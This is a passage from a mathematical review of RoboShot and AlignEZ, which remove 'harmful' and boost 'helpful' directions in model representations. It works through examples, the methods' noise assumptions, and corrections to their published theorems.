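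Dividing by $\langle v, v\rangle$ makes the length of $v$ irrelevant. If $v$ is exactly $z_s$, removal sets $\alpha_s$ to zero and leaves every other coefficient unchanged. Boosting doubles $\alpha_s$, so an absent concept stays absent and a negative coefficient becomes more negative.

The algorithm removes the harmful directions from $x$ one at a time, rescaling $x$ to length 1 after each removal, and then boosts the helpful directions in turn. Rescaling doesn't affect the prediction because it multiplies every class's score by the same factor.

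### A landbird over water

The paper works through an example with two concepts. It assumes that land is the exact opposite of water, $z_{\text{land}} = -z_{\text{water}}$, and that waterbird is the opposite of landbird, so one coefficient describes the background and another describes the bird. An image of a landbird over water has the vector

$$x = 0.7\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.3\,z_{\text{landbird}},$$

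and the two class vectors are

$$c_{\text{waterbird}} = 0.4\,z_{\text{water}} - 0.6\,z_{\text{landbird}}, \qquad c_{\text{landbird}} = -0.4\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.6\,z_{\text{landbird}}.$$

The waterbird score is $0.7\times 0.4 - 0.3\times 0.6 = 0.1$ and the landbird score is $-0.1$, so the classifier wrongly chooses waterbird. It makes this mistake because the image contains so much water, even though the class vectors contain more bird than background.

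Suppose the estimated harmful direction is slightly wrong, with $v = 0.9\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.1\,z_{\text{landbird}}$. Its inner product with $x$ is $0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66$, and its squared length is $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. Removing $v$ from $x$ therefore subtracts $(0.66/0.82)\,v \approx 0.805\,v$. The estimated helpful direction has the weights swapped, $0.1\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.9\,z_{\text{landbird}}$.

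| Stage | Water coefficient | Landbird coefficient | Waterbird score | Landbird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After removal | −0.024 | 0.220 | −0.14 | 0.14 |
| After boosting | −0.001 | 0.434 | −0.26 | 0.26 |

Removal alone corrects the prediction, and boosting widens the gap between the scores. However, the error in the harmful direction reduces the landbird coefficient by 27%, from 0.3 to 0.22. With an exact water direction, the coefficient would have stayed at 0.3 and the landbird score would have been 0.18.

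The true concepts in the example are at right angles, but errors in the estimates make the two estimated directions overlap, with a cosine of about 0.22.

### How RoboShot estimates its directions

The concepts $z_i$ exist only in the analysis, and neither RoboShot nor AlignEZ computes them. RoboShot instead prompts a language model about the task. For the bird images, one prompt is "What are the biased/spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds?" A typical answer is the pair "water background" and "land background". The model's text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and the normalised difference between the two vectors becomes a harmful direction. A second prompt is for the true characteristics of the two kinds of bird, and answers such as "short beak" and "long beak" provide the helpful directions in the same way.

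Taking a difference presumably cancels what both phrases share, such as the general idea of a background. This fits the example, which treats land and water as two ends of one axis.

When there are several answers, the method collects several vectors in each group. It then applies a QR decomposition, which replaces the vectors with mutually orthogonal ones that span the same subspace. It does this separately for the harmful and helpful groups, so a harmful direction can still overlap with a helpful one.

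Adila and colleagues also applied RoboShot to text classification, with vectors from the language models BERT and Ada. For text, they only removed harmful directions, because they found it less clear which concepts help and which hurt. For two datasets of toxic comments, they built the harmful directions from existing annotations of the demographic groups each comment mentioned, instead of from a language model's suggestions.

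### The same model inside a language model

*Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) extended the partition to language models. Its method, AlignEZ, edits a pretrained model's internal vectors as the model generates text, to bring its answers closer to human preferences without further training.

The move from classes to tokens is straightforward. At the last layer, the model compares its hidden vector $h$ with a vector $u_j$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the most probable next token is the one with the largest inner product. If $h = \sum_i\alpha_i z_i$ and $u_j = \sum_i\beta_{i,j}z_i$, that token is

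$$\hat y = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\beta_{i,j}.$$

Tokens now play the part of the classes. Reducing the harmful $\alpha$'s and increasing the helpful ones should favour better tokens.

AlignEZ gets its directions from answers that the model writes itself:

1. For each query, the method prompts the model to describe how a helpful assistant and a harmful one would answer.
2. The model writes an answer to fit each description. The method discards pairs of answers that are too similar in the model's own vector space.
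3. At each layer, the method records the MLP output at the last token of each answer, and subtracts the harmful answer's vector from the helpful one's.
4. It stacks these differences in a matrix and applies singular value decomposition (SVD). This returns mutually orthogonal directions of length 1, ordered by how much of the differences lies along them.

Not every direction applies to every query. To remove harmful content, AlignEZ uses the directions that have a positive cosine with the query's own vector, and to add helpful content it uses the rest. For each chosen direction $\theta$, the edit to the MLP output $x$ is

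$$x \leftarrow x - \text{ReLU}(\langle x,\theta\rangle)\,\theta \qquad\text{or}\qquad x \leftarrow x + \tanh(\langle x,\theta\rangle)\,\theta.$$

The first formula subtracts a projection only when it is positive. In the second, $\tanh$ is a smooth function with values between $-1$ and 1, so no single step can add a vector longer than 1. The experiments edited five layers, chosen because the query's vector had the largest projections on the estimated directions there.

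This selection looks fragile because it depends on the sign of each direction, and the paper gives no rule for choosing that sign. SVD can return either $\theta$ or $-\theta$, because both describe the same axis, but the sign determines whether a direction qualifies for removal or for boosting.

The theoretical analysis uses a simpler procedure, without the ReLU and the $\tanh$, and edits only the last layer:

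$$\hat h_- = h - \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\langle h,\theta_s\rangle}{\lVert\theta_s\rVert^2}\,\theta_s, \qquad \hat h_+ = h + \sum_{r=S+1}^{S+R}\frac{\langle h,\theta_r\rangle}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert^2}\,\theta_r.$$

These are RoboShot's formulas, applied to all the directions at once. RoboShot's analysis takes a similar shortcut by calculating every projection from the original $x$, although the algorithm boosts a vector that it has already edited. In the landbird example, the shortcut gives a final landbird coefficient of 0.59, while the algorithm gives 0.43. The theorems about how much each coefficient shrinks or grows therefore apply to idealised versions of both methods.

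### Which coefficients are random

Both papers treat some coefficients as constants and others as independent normal draws with mean zero.

| Coefficient | RoboShot | AlignEZ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and helpful, in the input | constant | constant |
| Benign, in the input | variance $\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}$ | no distribution stated |
| Target, in an estimated direction | constant | constant |
| Other harmful and helpful, in an estimated direction | variance $\sigma^2_{\text{insight}}$ | variance $\sigma^2_{\text{align}}$ |
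| Benign, in an estimated direction | variance $\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}$ | variance $\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}$ |

The terms $\sigma_{\text{insight}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{align}}$ both measure the amount of other task-related concepts in a direction that should capture only one, such as the 0.1 of landbird in the estimated water direction. The term $\sigma_{\text{benign}}$ measures the amount of concepts unrelated to the task. RoboShot's main text is ambiguous about the last row of the table, because its definition of $\sigma_{\text{insight}}$ covers every coefficient except the target. Its appendix assigns the benign coefficients to $\sigma_{\text{benign}}$, as AlignEZ does.

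The expected squared length of an estimated direction shows how the errors add up. Because the concepts are orthonormal, the squared length is the sum of the squared coefficients, and each random coefficient contributes its variance on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2 = \gamma_{t,t}^2 + (S+R-1)\,\sigma^2_{\text{align}} + B\,\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}.$$

For example, there might be 4,096 concepts, of which 10 are harmful and 10 are helpful, with $\gamma_{t,t} = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{align}} = 0.1$ and $\sigma_{\text{benign}} = 1/64$. The target then contributes 1 to the squared length of the estimated direction, and the 19 other task-related concepts contribute 0.19. The 4,076 benign concepts together contribute 0.995, almost as much as the target, although each one's error is tiny. As a result, the estimated direction is about 47 degrees away from the target concept's direction.

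RoboShot also treats the benign coefficients of the image and class vectors as random. It gives them the same variance as the benign coefficients of the estimated directions, probably for convenience. The paper says that $\sigma_{\text{benign}}$ depends on the amount of data and the training procedure behind the model, but it does not explain why one value should suit all three kinds of vector.

The two papers' assumptions give different distributions for the benign part of the readout $\langle x, v\rangle$, which is $\sum_b \alpha_b\gamma_b$. In AlignEZ, only $\gamma_b$ is random, so this sum is exactly Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}\sum_b\alpha_b^2$, and inputs with more benign content have noisier readouts. In RoboShot, both factors are random, and the variance is $B\sigma^4_{\text{benign}}$ for every input. The sum is then not exactly Gaussian, because products of two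 Gaussian variables aren't, but it is close to Gaussian when it has many terms.

RoboShot's setup also requires the weights in a representation to be non-negative. This conflicts with the noise model, where a Gaussian coefficient with mean zero is negative half the time, and with the landbird example, which treats land as negative water. The simplest approach is to ignore the restriction and read each "concept" as a contrast between two ends of an axis. A coefficient then gives a position between those ends, unlike the sparse, non-negative coefficients in Elhage and colleagues' toy model, where zero means that a concept is absent.

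The independence assumption is harder to reconcile with how the methods work. In the model, each estimated direction is one target concept plus its own independent errors. QR decomposition only rescales the first vector, but it removes from each later vector any component along the earlier ones. SVD finds the axes along which the answers differ most, and such an axis may mix several concepts that tend to change together. Both methods force the directions within a group to be exactly orthogonal, which requires $\sum_i\gamma_{i,1}\gamma_{i,2} = 0$ for any two of them. Independent random errors would satisfy this only by coincidence.

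Independent benign coefficients with equal variance would also scatter the inputs evenly in every benign direction. *MANCE* (2026), which introduces a family of methods for erasing concepts, instead assumes that the representations of natural inputs occupy a structured region with fewer dimensions than the full space. Its methods are designed to keep edited representations inside that region.

### What the labels mean

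"Harmful" in this model means bad for a chosen task. The water background hurts a bird classifier, but it would be the helpful concept for sorting photographs by landscape. Adila and Sala (2023) describe the harmful and helpful directions as priors that come with the task in their blog post about RoboShot, *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models With Foundation Models*.

AlignEZ uses the word "harmful" just as loosely. For requests likely to elicit dangerous answers, Adila and colleagues contrasted a "responsible and safety-first" assistant with a "malicious" one, which is close to the everyday meaning of harm. But for writing tasks, the harmful assistant was only "dull and boring", and in a test of mathematical reasoning, the harmful answers skipped the intermediate steps.

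Even within one task, the same concept can be helpful for some inputs and harmful for others, so a single label is a simplification. For example, a landbird over land might have the representation $x = -0.7\,z_{\text{water}} + 0.3\,z_{\text{landbird}}$. The background now supports the right answer, and the landbird score is 0.46. Removing the same estimated harmful direction as before lowers the score to 0.24. The prediction is still correct, but a smaller error elsewhere could now change it. Adila and colleagues found that, in real bird images, removal generally helped with unusual combinations of bird and background and hurt with common ones. Calling the background harmful therefore means choosing to give more weight to the unusual combinations.

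Some directions don't clearly belong to one group. In ALIGN, another image-text model, the harmful and helpful directions for the bird task were hard to tell apart. In a small Llama model, Adila and colleagues found that the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness were correlated, which limited how far they could control one without the other. The partition into harmful, helpful and benign has no category for a concept that is helpful in some respects and harmful in others.

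In RoboShot, a concept is benign if its effect averages zero over the assumed random draws, but it can still change an individual decision. Suppose the landbird image and both class vectors also contain 100 benign concepts, with $\sigma_{\text{benign}} = 0.1$. These concepts add $\sum_b\alpha_b(\beta_{b,1} - \beta_{b,0})$ to the difference between the two scores. Each term has mean zero and variance $0.01\times 0.02$, so the sum has variance 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14.

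After removal, the landbird score leads by 0.28, or two standard deviations, so the benign concepts alone would reverse the decision for about 2% of such images. After boosting, the lead grows to 0.52 and reversals become very rare. This supports boosting as well as removing, because removal alone does not increase the helpful signal relative to the benign noise.

A concept that consistently pushes images towards the wrong class cannot be benign under this definition, even if nobody has listed it as harmful. If such a concept is mistakenly counted as benign, the model represents a systematic bias as random noise.

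### No room for superposition

Adila and colleagues assume orthonormal concepts "for simplicity", and AlignEZ keeps the assumption. This rules out superposition, because a space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ orthogonal directions. AlignEZ also assumes that the concepts form a basis, so there are exactly as many concepts as dimensions. RoboShot's simulations have the same structure. One uses 12 harmful, 12 helpful and 12 benign concepts in 36 dimensions.

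If the true directions overlap but are linearly independent, a change of coordinates can make them orthonormal. But the change also alters which vectors are perpendicular, so the orthogonal projections that RoboShot and AlignEZ subtract are no longer orthogonal in the new coordinates.

*Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) constructs the separate axes that the Wisconsin model assumes. It applies an invertible transformation intended to give each concept its own coordinate, sets the harmful coordinates to zero and then reverses the transformation. The other coordinates in the transformed space don't change. However, a space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ coordinates, so at most $d$ concepts can each have their own.

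When there are more concepts than dimensions, the coefficients are no longer well defined. The three directions at 120 degrees in the plane satisfy $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$, so the vector $(1, 0)$ can be written as one unit of the first concept or as minus one unit of each of the other two. If the first concept is harmful and the others are helpful, the amount of harm in the vector is undefined without a further rule, such as preferring the explanation with the fewest active concepts. The Wisconsin model has no such rule. The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) describes a collection of concept vectors as a generating set and calls it a basis only "by abusing the language".

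Removing a harmful direction also weakens a helpful concept if their true directions overlap. Suppose that a harmful direction $w_s$ and a helpful direction $w_r$ have an inner product of 0.3, and that the representation is $a\,w_s + b\,w_r$. Removing exactly $w_s$ leaves $b(w_r - 0.3\,w_s)$. The readout along $w_r$ is then $0.91\,b$, so the edit removes 9% of the helpful concept even though the harmful direction was estimated perfectly. Under the orthonormal model, removing the exact harmful direction would leave the helpful concept intact.

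The model can reproduce this loss only by treating the exact direction as a faulty estimate. If we take $z_r = w_r$ as one axis and let $z_s$ be the part of $w_s$ at right angles to it, rescaled to length 1, then

$$w_s \approx 0.954\,z_s + 0.3\,z_r.$$

This has the same form as the estimated water direction in the landbird example, with a target coefficient of 0.954 and an error of 0.3. Here, however, the 0.3 is a fixed property of the network, so better estimates cannot reduce it.

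## What do the model's theorems prove?

The theorems for RoboShot and AlignEZ bound a concept's coefficient after an edit, averaged over random errors in the estimated directions. They show that removal shrinks a harmful coefficient and boosting enlarges a helpful one, by amounts that depend on how accurate the estimated directions are. The theorems don't cover the accuracy of the edited model's predictions. Both papers use the same argument, which is easiest to follow for a single harmful direction.

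### Removing one harmful direction

Let $h = \sum_i\alpha_i z_i$ be the representation and $\theta = \sum_i\gamma_i z_i$ the estimate of harmful concept $s$. Because the concepts are orthonormal, the readout is $\langle h,\theta\rangle = \sum_i\alpha_i\gamma_i$ and the squared length of $\theta$ is $T = \sum_i\gamma_i^2$. Removal subtracts $\langle h,\theta\rangle/T$ times $\theta$, so the coefficient of $z_s$ becomes

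$$\alpha_s' = \alpha_s - \frac{\gamma_s}{T}\sum_i\alpha_i\gamma_i = \alpha_s\left(1-\frac{\gamma_s^2}{T}\right) - \frac{\gamma_s}{T}\sum_{i\neq s}\alpha_i\gamma_i.$$

The first part is what remains of the harmful concept. The second part consists of cross terms, one for every other concept present in both the input and the estimated direction.

In the landbird example, removal changed the water coefficient from 0.7 to −0.024. The first part of the formula gives 0.009 and the cross term gives −0.033. The cross term is negative because the estimated water direction contained $+0.1$ of landbird. If that error had been $-0.1$, the cross term would have been $+0.033$ and the result would have been 0.041. If the two errors are equally likely, the cross term averages zero.

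The general proof uses the same symmetry. Changing the sign of one error $\gamma_i$ reverses its cross term but leaves $T$ unchanged, since $T$ contains only squares. A normal error with mean zero is as likely to be positive as negative, so every cross term averages zero, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_s'] = \alpha_s\left(1 - \gamma_s^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\right]\right).$$

The average of $1/T$ has no simple formula, but the average of $T$ does. Jensen's inequality connects them: for a positive random quantity, the average of the reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average. (For the numbers 1 and 3, these are $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac12$.) Write $V$ for the total variance of the errors, which is $(S+R-1)\sigma^2_{\text{align}} + B\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}$ in AlignEZ's notation. Then $T$ averages $\gamma_s^2 + V$, and

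$$|\mathbb{E}[\alpha_s']| \leq \frac{V}{\gamma_s^2+V}\,|\alpha_s|.$$

### The share removed is a squared cosine

The ratio $\gamma_s^2/T$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one. On average, removing the estimated direction therefore reduces the harmful coefficient by a fraction equal to the average squared cosine. For example, an estimate that is 45 degrees off removes half of the coefficient.

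The number of other concepts matters because their errors add up. Suppose the target coefficient is 1 and each of the other concepts contributes an independent error with standard deviation 0.1.

| Other concepts | Typical angle | Bound on the average share left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18° | 9% |
| 100 | 45° | 50% |
| 1,000 | 72° | 91% |

Jensen's inequality costs almost nothing here. The exact averages are below the bounds by a quarter of a percentage point at most.

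More data can compensate if the errors are independent. With 1,000 other concepts, ten times as many examples would reduce the bound from 91% to 50%, and a hundred times as many would reduce it to 9%.

Adila and colleagues checked RoboShot's theorems on synthetic data with one harmful, one helpful and one benign concept. They varied the noise in the estimated directions and repeated each run 100 times. RoboShot recovered the accuracy on the group of inputs where the classifier does worst, as long as the noise was no more than 10 to 20% of the target coefficient.

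That agrees with the theory, but a test with only three concepts is easy. With noise at 20% of the target and a negligible benign error, the bound leaves about 4% of the harmful coefficient. With the same noise from each of 4,095 other concepts, it leaves over 99%. Returning to 4% would require cutting the noise per concept to about 0.3% of the target.

### Several directions at once

AlignEZ's Theorem 3.1 covers the removal of $S$ harmful directions. In the notation above, it states that

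$$|\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{s,-}]| \leq |\alpha_s|\left(\frac{V}{\gamma_{s,s}^2+V} + \sum_{t\neq s}\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{align}}}{\gamma_{t,t}^2}\right),$$

where $\alpha_{s,-}$ is the coefficient after removal and the sum is over the other harmful directions. The first term is the single-direction result. The second arises because each of the other directions also contains a little of concept $s$.

The second term is usually unnecessary. Those other directions subtract some of concept $s$ too, so on average they help the removal. The proof bounds the size of each contribution separately and adds them up, which loses the sign. If we keep the sign, the average is

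$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{s,-}] = \alpha_s\left(1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma_{s,s}^2}{T_s}\right] - \sum_{t\neq s}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\gamma_{s,t}^2}{T_t}\right]\right),$$

where $T_t$ is the squared length of direction $t$. When all the target coefficients have the same size, the bracket cannot fall below zero, and the first term of the theorem is a valid bound by itself.

The earlier example has 4,096 concepts, 10 of them harmful and 10 helpful, with target coefficients of 1, $\sigma_{\text{align}} = 0.1$ and $\sigma_{\text{benign}} = 1/64$. The theorem allows up to 63% of a harmful coefficient to remain, 54% from the first term and 9% from the second. The exact average is about 50%.

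Removal also affects the concepts that it should leave alone. Theorem C.2 in AlignEZ's appendix bounds the average change in a helpful or benign coefficient:

$$|\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{r,-}-\alpha_r]| \leq |\alpha_r|\sum_{t=1}^{S}\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{align}}}{\gamma_{t,t}^2}.$$

The derivation is the same, except that concept $r$ is now an error in every direction and never the target. Only its own squared error remains after averaging. In the example, the bound is 10% and the actual average loss is just under 5%. Removal therefore leaves about half of each harmful coefficient but 95% of each helpful one. This selectivity is the theorems' main result, and it holds even though the estimated directions are 47 degrees off.

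The bound in C.2 uses the wrong noise term for benign concepts. Their errors have variance $\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}$, which should replace $\sigma^2_{\text{align}}$. The printed bound still holds for them when $\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}$ is smaller than $\sigma^2_{\text{align}}$, as in the example, but it can fail when $\sigma^2_{\text{benign}}$ is larger.

For boosting, AlignEZ's Theorem 3.2 gives a lower bound. In the form that the appendix proves, it is

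$$\mathbb{E}[\alpha_{r,+}] \geq \left(1+\frac{\gamma_{r,r}^2}{\gamma_{r,r}^2+V}\right)\alpha_r.$$

A perfect direction doubles the helpful coefficient, and a very poor one leaves it almost unchanged. In the example, the guaranteed factor is 1.46. The inequality requires $\alpha_r \ge 0$, a condition the theorem doesn't state.

The main text of the AlignEZ paper gives $S+B-1$ in this theorem, but the appendix derives $S+R-1$. The appendix is right, because the errors with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{align}}$ belong to the harmful and helpful concepts. The mistake matters when there are many benign concepts. In the example, it raises the number of noisy concepts from 19 to 4,085 and lowers the guaranteed factor from 1.46 to 1.02, which would lead a reader to conclude that boosting does almost nothing.

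### RoboShot's versions

RoboShot's theorems came first and are looser. They use one noise level, $\sigma_{\text{insight}}$, for all $k-1$ concepts other than the target, where $k = S+R+B$. They also describe removal and boosting together. Theorem 4.1 bounds a harmful coefficient $A_s$ after both:

$$|\mathbb{E}[A_s]| \leq |\alpha_s|\left(\frac{(k-1)\sigma^2_{\text{insight}}}{\gamma_{s,s}^2} + \sum_{t\neq s}\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{insight}}}{\gamma_{t,t}^2}\right).$$

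Here the sum includes the helpful directions as well, because boosting them puts back a little of the harmful concept.

The first term lacks the $V$ in the denominator because the proof replaces $T$ with its smallest possible value, $\gamma_{s,s}^2$. For 10, 100 and 1,000 other concepts with errors of 0.1, this term is 10%, 100% and 1,000%. With 100 or more, the theorem no longer guarantees that removal shrinks the harmful coefficient. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the factor $k-1$ "can look daunting" and give the sharper ratio in a corollary for removal alone. AlignEZ puts the sharper ratio in its main theorem, but its appendix restates the theorem in the loose form and then proves the sharper one.

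The bounds also omit the separate benign noise in RoboShot's model, though they still hold if it is the smaller of the two kinds of noise. AlignEZ fixed this omission for the target concept by counting the two kinds separately.

### A mistake in the combined proof

RoboShot's Theorem 4.2 concerns a helpful coefficient after both removal and boosting. It states that

$$\mathbb{E}[A_r] \geq \left(1+\frac{\gamma_{r,r}^2}{\gamma_{r,r}^2+(k-1)\sigma^2_{\text{insight}}}\right)\alpha_r,$$

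provided that $\alpha_s\leq 0$ for every harmful concept. The appendix proves exactly the same bound for boosting alone, so the theorem implies that removal costs the helpful concepts nothing.

There are two reasons to doubt this. First, the paper's Theorem C.2 bounds a change in helpful coefficients under removal, and the calculation behind it shows that the change is a loss on average. Second, the result has a condition on the sign of $\alpha_s$, but a correct result shouldn't depend on that sign, because replacing $z_s$ by $-z_s$ flips it without changing the representation. In the landbird example, $+0.7$ of water is the same as $-0.7$ of land.

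Recomputing the step locates the problem. Removal changes the coefficient of helpful concept $r$ by

$$-\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\alpha_i\,\gamma_{i,s}\,\gamma_{r,s}}{T_s}.$$

By the symmetry argument, a term averages to zero unless its two errors are the same one, which requires $i=r$. The surviving term is $-\alpha_r\gamma_{r,s}^2/T_s$, with the helpful coefficient $\alpha_r$, but the published proof uses the harmful coefficient $\alpha_s$ instead. The proof assumes $\alpha_s\leq 0$, which makes the term look positive or zero, and drops it to get a lower bound. With the right coefficient, the term is negative whenever the helpful concept is present, so it cannot be dropped.

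Subtracting the loss allowed by C.2 gives a bound that does hold when $\alpha_r\geq 0$:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_r] \geq \left(1+\frac{\gamma_{r,r}^2}{\gamma_{r,r}^2+(k-1)\sigma^2_{\text{insight}}} - \sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{insight}}}{\gamma_{s,s}^2}\right)\alpha_r.$$

The theorem needs no condition on the harmful coefficients. Such a condition, combined with the non-negative weights that RoboShot's setup requires, would restrict the theorem to inputs with no harmful content.

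The size of the error depends on the balance of harmful and helpful concepts. Each of the other helpful directions adds back a little of concept $r$, which almost cancels the loss when there are as many helpful directions as harmful ones. In the example with 10 of each, the true average falls short of the printed bound by less than 0.5% of $\alpha_r$.

The cancellation fails when harmful directions greatly outnumber helpful ones. Suppose there is one helpful concept and no benign ones, the target coefficients are 1, and the errors are 0.1.

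| Harmful concepts | Printed lower bound | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50 $\alpha_r$ | 1.00 $\alpha_r$ |
| 300 | 1.25 $\alpha_r$ | 0.50 $\alpha_r$ |

In the second case, contrary to the theorem, RoboShot's formula halves the helpful coefficient instead of enlarging it. AlignEZ's theorems don't contain this mistake because they treat removal and boosting separately.

### An average can hide large errors

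All these results concern averages over many hypothetical estimates of the same direction. Anyone using the method has only one estimate, and its cross terms don't vanish. Neither paper bounds their variance, but we can calculate it. If $T$ stays close to its average, the cross terms for a single direction have a variance of about

$$\frac{\gamma_s^2}{(\gamma_s^2+V)^2}\sum_{i\neq s}\alpha_i^2\sigma_i^2,$$

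where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error for concept $i$.

If there are again 100 other concepts with errors of 0.1, and the target and all the others have coefficient 1 in the input, the variance is $1/4$. The harmful coefficient after removal averages about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a result anywhere between 0 and 1 would not be unusual.

Removal increases the harmful coefficient when the harmful concept is present but the readout along $\theta$ is negative. The readout here is 1 plus a normal error with standard deviation 1, so this happens with probability 16%. Removal also overshoots and makes the coefficient negative about 16% of the time.

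| Other concepts, all present | Average left | Standard deviation | Chance that removal increases harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 38% |

In the last row, the edit is only slightly more likely than not to produce a reduction in any single case, even though Theorem 3.1 correctly guarantees a reduction on average.

Sparsity greatly reduces the variance of the share left without changing its average. The average depends on how many concepts contaminate the estimated direction, whereas the variance depends only on those that are also present in the input. If only 10 of the 100 other concepts are present, the average is still 0.5 but the standard deviation drops to 0.16.

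When the estimated direction is fixed, cross terms average out over inputs if the other coefficients vary around zero. But a concept present in nearly every input, perhaps one connected with English grammar, adds nearly the same error every time. Averaging over more inputs would not give the theorem's average, because the theorem averages over new estimates of the direction.

### Do the directions have to be Gaussian?

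The theorems assume independent normal errors, but the estimated directions are exactly orthogonal, which conflicts with that assumption. How much this matters depends on how much dependence orthogonality creates between the errors in different directions.

Jiang (2006), in *How many entries of a typical orthogonal matrix can be approximated*, determined how large a block of a random orthogonal matrix can be before such a dependence becomes detectable. The matrix is $n\times n$, drawn uniformly from all orthogonal matrices, and its entries are multiplied by $\sqrt n$. As $n$ grows, the entries in a corner block become indistinguishable from independent normal draws if both sides of the block grow more slowly than $\sqrt n$, but not if both sides grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$. When $n = 4096$, $\sqrt n$ is 64, but every estimated direction has 4,096 coefficients, so complete directions do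 not meet the first condition.

They do much better on a looser one. Jiang also asked how many columns can have all their entries close to matching normal draws, and found that the number must grow more slowly than $n/\ln n$, which is about 490 here. For 20 columns, the limiting formula gives a largest discrepancy of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. So a few orthogonal directions in a large space are not very different from a few independent ones. But estimated directions are useful only because they aren't uniformly random, so this result settles only the part of the problem that orthogonality causes.

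The averages in the theorems also hold under much weaker assumptions than the papers make. The proofs use only the variance of each error and the fact that reversing an error's sign leaves everything else equally likely, so the errors need not be Gaussian. If each of 100 errors were set to $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ by a coin toss, the squared length would always be exactly 2, and removal would leave exactly 50% on average. Orthogonal directions can have this symmetry too, because reversing the sign of one coordinate in every direction keeps them all orthogonal. The averages need not hold if errors tend to agree in sign with the other concepts in the input, because their cross terms then do not average to zero.

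The theorems rely on each direction having its own target. Suppose three estimated directions are identical. RoboShot's algorithm removes the direction the first time and the other two removals change nothing, but boosting doubles the coefficient three times, to eight times its original value. The simplified formula in the theorems instead subtracts all three projections from the original vector, which turns a harmful coefficient of 1 into −2.

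The QR decomposition prevents such repetition, and Adila and colleagues tested RoboShot without it. In tasks with two classes, the method usually worked about as well, which they attribute to the suggested directions already being nearly orthogonal. In tasks with more classes, the method builds directions from many pairs of classes, and boosting failed. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one CLIP model's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 33.0%. With removal alone, it was still 82.9% without the decomposition. The method therefore needs the decomposition, even though this step contradicts the independence assumption.

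### What the analysis leaves out

AlignEZ's theorems leave out the ReLU, the $\tanh$ and the choice of layers, and each omission changes the result. The ReLU skips removal when the readout is negative. If the estimated direction points towards the harmful concept, removal would have increased the harm in exactly those cases. In the example with 100 other concepts, the ReLU reduces the average share left from 50% to about 46%. If the direction has the opposite sign, the ReLU blocks most of the useful edits, and the harmful coefficient rises by about 4% on average.

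The theorem's formula for boosting agrees with the actual method only for small readouts, because the method uses a $\tanh$ that limits the amount added. For a direction of length 1 and a readout of 3, the formula adds 3 along the direction, while the method adds just under 1.

Selecting directions for each query creates a subtler problem, because the selection depends on the same readouts that the theorem treats as random. To add helpful content, Adila and colleagues keep the directions whose cosine with the query's vector is zero or negative. In the theorem, the edit applies to that same vector. If a direction points towards a helpful concept that is present in the query, but errors make its readout negative, adding the projection moves the vector away from the concept. In the example with 100 other concepts, the helpful coefficient falls from 1 to 0.74 on average in the selected cases,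 whereas the theorem guarantees a rise to at least 1.5.

This calculation assumes that the signs of the directions are meaningful. If the decomposition's signs are effectively random, so is the selection, and the theorem's average holds for the selected directions. In practice, AlignEZ also edits the vectors of the text that the model generates, whose readouts can differ from the query's. Still, the theorem describes the method only under the odd requirement that the selection rule has no systematic effect.

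The actual edits also apply to MLP outputs in five layers rather than to the final vector. Removing a direction from one of these outputs doesn't remove what other layers have added to the residual stream along that direction, and later layers can transform the edited vector in ways that a sum of projections can't describe. The final coefficient could therefore fall outside the bounds.

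## Do experiments support the model's assumptions?

Experiments with RoboShot and AlignEZ show that removing and boosting directions usually improves benchmark scores. These results don't establish that the errors in the directions are independent, Gaussian and centred on zero, because an edit can work whenever the estimated direction is close enough to the right one, whatever the distribution of its errors. Adila and colleagues tested the noise model more directly in the RoboShot paper of September 2023, with two simulations and an experiment on CLIP.

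### Simulated data

The first simulation tested the theorems with three concepts and four groups of 2,500 inputs. In two groups, the harmful concept pointed towards the correct class. In the other two, it pointed towards the wrong class as strongly as the helpful concept pointed towards the right one, so an unedited classifier would get about half of these inputs right. Removing the exact harmful direction would raise this to over 90%. RoboShot recovered the lost accuracy at noise levels up to 10 to 20% of the signal.

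This result supports the algebra behind the theorems. It could not have contradicted the Gaussian assumption, because the simulation drew the errors from a normal distribution. The simulation also hardly tested the treatment of benign concepts. Both class vectors contained the same amount of the benign concept, so it cancelled out of the comparison, and the benign noise in the estimated directions was only 1% of the signal.

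The second simulation had 12 concepts of each kind. Accuracy rose with the number of estimated directions until they covered all the harmful and helpful concepts. On real data, accuracy also rose almost linearly with the number of directions. The theory predicts this, but so would any explanation in which a task has several harmful concepts and each direction captures only some of them.

### Averaging related phrases

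The experiment on CLIP tested whether the unwanted parts of a text vector average out like noise. CLIP's vector for "land" probably also has components for sky and cattle, because land, sky and cattle often appear together in the training data. Adila and colleagues used a language model to list many concepts related to the target, then averaged the concepts' vectors. If each vector contains the same target component plus random extras, the average should be a cleaner version of the target.

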